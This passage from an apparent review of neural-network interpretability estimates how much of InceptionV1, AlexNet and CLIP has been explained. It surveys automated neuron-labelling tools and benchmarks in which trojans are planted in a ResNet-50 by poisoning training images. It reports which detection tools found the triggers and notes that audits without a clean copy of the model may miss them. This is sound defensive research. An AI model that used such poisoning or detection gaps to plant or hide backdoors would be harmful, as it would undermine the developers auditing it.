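A stricter count includes only neurons that a person has examined and either named or sorted into a family. The strictest count includes only neurons whose explanations someone has tested beyond the examples that activate them most, for instance with artificial images, weaker activations or the weights.

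InceptionV1 has 320 neurons in its first three convolutional layers and 5,488 in the outputs of its nine modules, so 5,808 altogether. The OpenAI group's catalogue of early vision covers 1,056 of them:

$$\frac{1056}{5808}\approx 18\%$$

This estimate is generous, because the group spent only minutes on many of these neurons and could not place all of them in a family. The group also put the network's total at around 10,000 neurons, which would reduce the share to about 11%. Tested explanations exist for the ten curve detectors and, in somewhat less detail, for the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. Together, these detectors make up 0.4% of the network. Tripling that number to allow for other circuits the group studied would still give little more than 1%.

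The closest thing to a catalogue of AlexNet's neurons comes from Bau and colleagues. Their raters looked at neurons from all five convolutional layers of a version trained to recognize places. These layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 neurons, or 1,376 in total. The raters could make sense of 194 neurons (76%) in the last convolutional layer.

OpenAI's researchers classified a sample of 50 neurons from the last layer of CLIP RN50x4 and found 76% of them interpretable. If the sample is typical, about 1,950 of that layer's 2,560 neurons are interpretable. But the layer is the output of one of 26 blocks, which together output 33,280 neurons. The researchers plotted responses across the full range of activation for three neurons, those for Trump, mental illness and East Africa.

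| Network | Neurons counted | Examined and sorted by people | Tested in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1,376 | neurons from all five layers; 194 of 256 interpretable in the last | a few high-low frequency detectors |
| InceptionV1 | 5,808 | 1,056 (18%) | about 25 (0.4%) |
| CLIP RN50x4, image half | 33,280 | 50 (0.2%) in the random sample | 3 (0.01%) |

The decline in the table depends partly on how neurons are counted. CLIP's blocks have shortcut connections, so the six blocks of the last stage repeatedly update the same 2,560 running totals. If each of the four stages is counted once, the network has 4,800 neurons, and the last layer makes up more than half of them. The researchers also looked at many CLIP neurons outside the random sample when they sorted examples into families. Still, no way of counting brings the share of CLIP neurons tested close to 1%, and the tests were less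 thorough than those for the curve detectors, because nobody traced the three neurons back to the pixels.

The shares also count all neurons equally. A few hundred neurons might account for most of what a network does, so explaining 1% of the neurons could explain much more than 1% of the behaviour. The sparse readout of CLIP, which uses three neurons per class, is some evidence for this, but its low accuracy shows that those neurons leave much unexplained.

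### What it costs to explain a neuron

The ten neurons in *Curve Detectors* took months to study. If that means three months, studying all 5,808 neurons in InceptionV1 at the same rate would take about 145 years. This estimate is surely too pessimistic, because much of the time went into developing techniques that also work for other neurons, such as drawing artificial stimuli. The researchers also say they understood the basics of the family at first glance. At five minutes per neuron, one person could look at the whole network in about 480 hours, or twelve working weeks. The time needed to explain the network therefore depends on what counts as an explanation.

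Labelling images by hand took part of that time. Cammarata labelled over 800 for a single curve neuron, and the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* record more than 1,500 for the three CLIP neurons, about 500 each. At that rate, the last layer of CLIP would need 1.28 million labels, roughly the number of training images in ImageNet. The work is also hard to do well for long. After hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was in the picture or an illusion.

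Paying crowd workers to test neurons is cheaper, but it only measures how predictable each neuron is and doesn't describe what it detects. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their forced-choice test on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons, with 30 people judging each one, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000, or about $3.60 per neuron. The same test on 33,280 CLIP neurons would cost about $120,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. An automated version of the test later scored more than 70 million neurons, which would have cost about $250 million with human judges.

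### Grouping neurons automatically

Many neurons detect nearly the same thing, so a program that groups them reduces the number of things a person has to look at. Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, did this for InceptionV1. For each neuron, their program finds the 200 images that activate it most and compares neurons by how many of these images they share:

$$s=\frac{|X_i\cap X_j|}{|X_i\cup X_j|}$$

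Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the two sets of images. Comparing every pair of neurons would be slow, so the program uses hashing. It computes short random codes from each set, in such a way that two sets receive the same code with probability $s$. It then puts two neurons in the same preliminary group if they agree on all three codes in at least one of 2,000 batches, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-s^3)^{2000}$$

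Two neurons that share 36 of their 200 images have $s\approx0.1$ and end up together about 86% of the time. If they share only 8, this happens less than 2% of the time. The running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square.

Cars and roads tend to appear in the same photographs, so shared images alone are not enough to tell their neurons apart. The program separates them in a second step by comparing where in the images the neurons are active. The whole analysis took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. It also found neurons for watermarks, which the program placed far from all others because a watermark can appear on a picture of anything.

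To check the groups, Park and colleagues showed 244 people the example patches of six neurons at a time. Usually five came from one group and the sixth was an intruder from elsewhere in the network. Participants had to select the neurons that belonged together, without knowing whether there was an intruder. They wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for groups that the researchers had picked by hand. When all six neurons were chosen at random, people still saw a pattern 30.6% of the time.

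The test shows that the patches in a group look alike, but not that the network uses the neurons in the same way. People still had to name the groups, and the program could not divide a neuron like 4e:55, which seemed to belong with both cats and cars.

### CLIP as a tool for reading other networks

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) automated the naming of neurons. Network Dissection needed a dataset in which people had outlined every concept. CLIP measures how well an image matches a piece of text, so CLIP-Dissect needs only unlabelled images and a list of candidate words.

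The method has three steps. CLIP first scores every image $i$ against every word $j$, giving a table with entries $P_{ij}=I_i\cdot T_j$. The program then runs the same images through the network under study and records the neuron's average activation for each. Finally, it picks the word whose column in the table is most similar to the neuron's list of activations. A small example with invented numbers:

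| Image | Neuron's activation | Match with "dog" | Match with "lawn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dog on a sofa | 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Empty lawn | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Empty sofa | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With correlation as the measure of similarity, "dog" scores 0.99 and "lawn" 0.12, so the neuron gets the label "dog". The empty lawn distinguishes the two labels. Someone who saw only the neuron's strongest example could not have told them apart.

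So a year after OpenAI's researchers had treated CLIP as the harder test for interpretability, it had become a tool for interpreting other networks. A more capable model can reduce the work of studying the others, and comparing neuron pictures misses this way of keeping up. But CLIP's faults carry over into the labels. CLIP responds to written words, so a photograph of a shop sign that says "dog" could count as evidence for the label "dog" even if the neuron responds to signs. The label must also be a word on the list, so a neuron for high-low frequency boundaries would get whichever wrong word fits best.

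MILAN, a system that Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues presented in 2022, writes free descriptions instead. The researchers collected people's descriptions of the image regions that most activated thousands of neurons, and trained a captioning model on them. For a new neuron with top regions $E$, MILAN looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

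The second term penalizes descriptions that would fit almost any neuron. Suppose the model gives "animals" a probability of 0.4 for these regions and 0.1 in general, and gives "dog faces" 0.2 for these regions and 0.01 in general. With $\lambda=1$, MILAN chooses "dog faces", because it is twenty times as likely for these regions as in general, while "animals" is only four times as likely. MILAN still depends on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, so it would probably have described CLIP's East Africa neuron as a detector of flags and country names.

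MAIA, from 2024, is an agent built on a model that processes both images and text, and it can go beyond dataset examples by running its own experiments. It can look at the examples, propose an explanation of a neuron, generate or edit images to test it, and revise the explanation when the neuron doesn't respond as expected. The OpenAI group did something similar by hand with artificial curves. In tests of how well descriptions predicted a neuron's response to new images, MAIA's did better than MILAN's and about as well as those of human experts.

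It is hard to say how accurate automated labelling has become, because each team used a different check.

| Labels or groups | Check | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | People accept or reject the label | 71% accepted | 91% for labels written by people |
| Park and colleagues | People pick out the group | Intruder included 11.8% of the time | 6.1% for hand-picked groups |
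| Dravid and colleagues, using GPT-5.4 | The model predicts which new images activate the neuron | 79% correct | 50% by guessing |

Only the last check required a prediction, and it used the images that activated each neuron most strongly, where the task is easiest. A label that passes this check may still be wrong about most of the neuron's activity.

### Planted flaws

Coverage and accuracy matter less if the explanations help people find problems. This is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of a network's flaws to compare with what people find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting the flaws themselves.

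They briefly retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after altering a small share of the images, so that it learned twelve "trojans", each of which links a trigger to a wrong class. Four triggers were patches pasted into the image, such as a smiley emoji that made the network classify the image as "bullfrog". Four were styles that changed the texture of the whole picture, such as elephant skin for "ice cream". The other four were ordinary objects that already appeared in some photographs, such as a fork for "cicada". The patches and styles worked in 82% to 100% of validation images, and the objects in 31% to 43%. Accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would have shown little sign of the trojans.

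Nine tools then produced pictures meant to reveal each trigger, without access to images that contained it. For every tool, 100 people saw its ten best pictures for a trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

| Tool | How it makes pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Reconstructs a small trigger, with penalties on its size | Among the worst |
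| Feature visualization with waves, of the class or of inner neurons | The standard 2017 image representation | Among the worst |
| Feature visualization with a drawing network, of inner neurons | A small network computes each pixel's colour from its position | Worse than for the class |
| Feature visualization with a drawing network, of the class | The same | Among the best |
| Adversarial patch | Optimizes a patch that causes the wrong answer in many photographs | Neither among the best nor the worst |
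| Robust feature-level adversaries, two versions | An image generator draws the patch | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Searches real images for patches that resemble the generated ones | Among the best |

With the best single tool, people chose the right answer 49% of the time. After correcting for lucky guesses among the eight options, this means they recognized the trigger in about 42% of cases. They did slightly better when shown the pictures from all nine tools together, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool worked for the style triggers.

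The standard method of feature visualization thus failed at the task, although the same objective did fairly well with a different way of representing the image. Participants in the forced-choice test had learned something from the standard pictures, so the failure probably has to do with the pictures' purpose. An image optimized for "bullfrog" mostly shows frogs. The emoji also makes the network answer "bullfrog", but it is a less typical cause, and nothing in the optimization favors it. The more successful tools looked for patches that make the network classify some other photograph as a bullfrog.

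Pictures of inner neurons did even worse. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the layer before the output, one at a time, and visualized the ten that most increased the network's output for the target class. Those pictures helped less than ten pictures of the class itself, even though a program had picked out the most relevant neurons. This is discouraging for attempts to understand networks neuron by neuron. The researchers suggest that a trigger works through a pattern across many neurons, and that most of what any one neuron shows is irrelevant to the trigger.

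The benchmark may be too easy in some respects. Networks tend to learn planted associations very strongly, and the participants chose from eight options. They also saw pictures for the affected class, whereas an auditor would have to search all 1,000 classes, or 10,000 pictures at ten per class. But the benchmark is unfair to the methods too, since a researcher who suspected a fork would test this by pasting one into a photograph. Casper and colleagues caution that failing their test is not strong evidence that a tool is useless.

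### The 2024 competition

A follow-up competition included four more trojans whose triggers the organizers kept secret, and entrants could use any method to find them. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the guesses.

| Entry | Approach | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Real patches that resemble generated ones | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | A descendant of feature visualization | 3 of 4 |
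| FEUD | Optimized patch, described by CLIP and redrawn by an image generator | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Tests words, using CLIP's text encoder | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to draw the patch | 4 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 also beat the earlier record of 49% on the original twelve. The results are much better than those of 2023 and suggest that experts with good tools can find planted objects. TextCAVs also uses CLIP to study another network. It converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction in that network's activations, then measures how much a step in that direction raises the score for "drum".

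However, both entries with a perfect score compared the altered network with a clean one. TextCAVs looked for concepts that mattered to the altered network but not to an ordinary ImageNet model, which filters out the concepts normally associated with drums. Someone auditing a new model for flaws it acquired in its original training would have no clean copy to compare it with. People who saw the competition's pictures also still could not identify the styles.

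### Successes on record

The published successes look more impressive than these scores. Zeiler and Fergus repaired AlexNet, Carter and colleagues predicted errors from an activation atlas, and the discovery of a money neuron in CLIP led to a typographic attack. The competition report also cites several other studies, including MILAN, that used interpretability tools to find combinations of features that fool a classifier.

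None of these required explaining much of a network. The AlexNet repair used two layers, and the dollar-sign attack used one neuron. Explaining only 1% of a network therefore doesn't rule out useful results, as long as any useful result will do. A researcher browsing an atlas can notice a baseball, try an attack based on it, and publish the attack if it works. In the tests with planted flaws, people had to use the same tools to find a particular fault. Safety checks are mostly like these tests, because a developer who finds one surprising weakness still doesn't know how many others the pictures didn't show.
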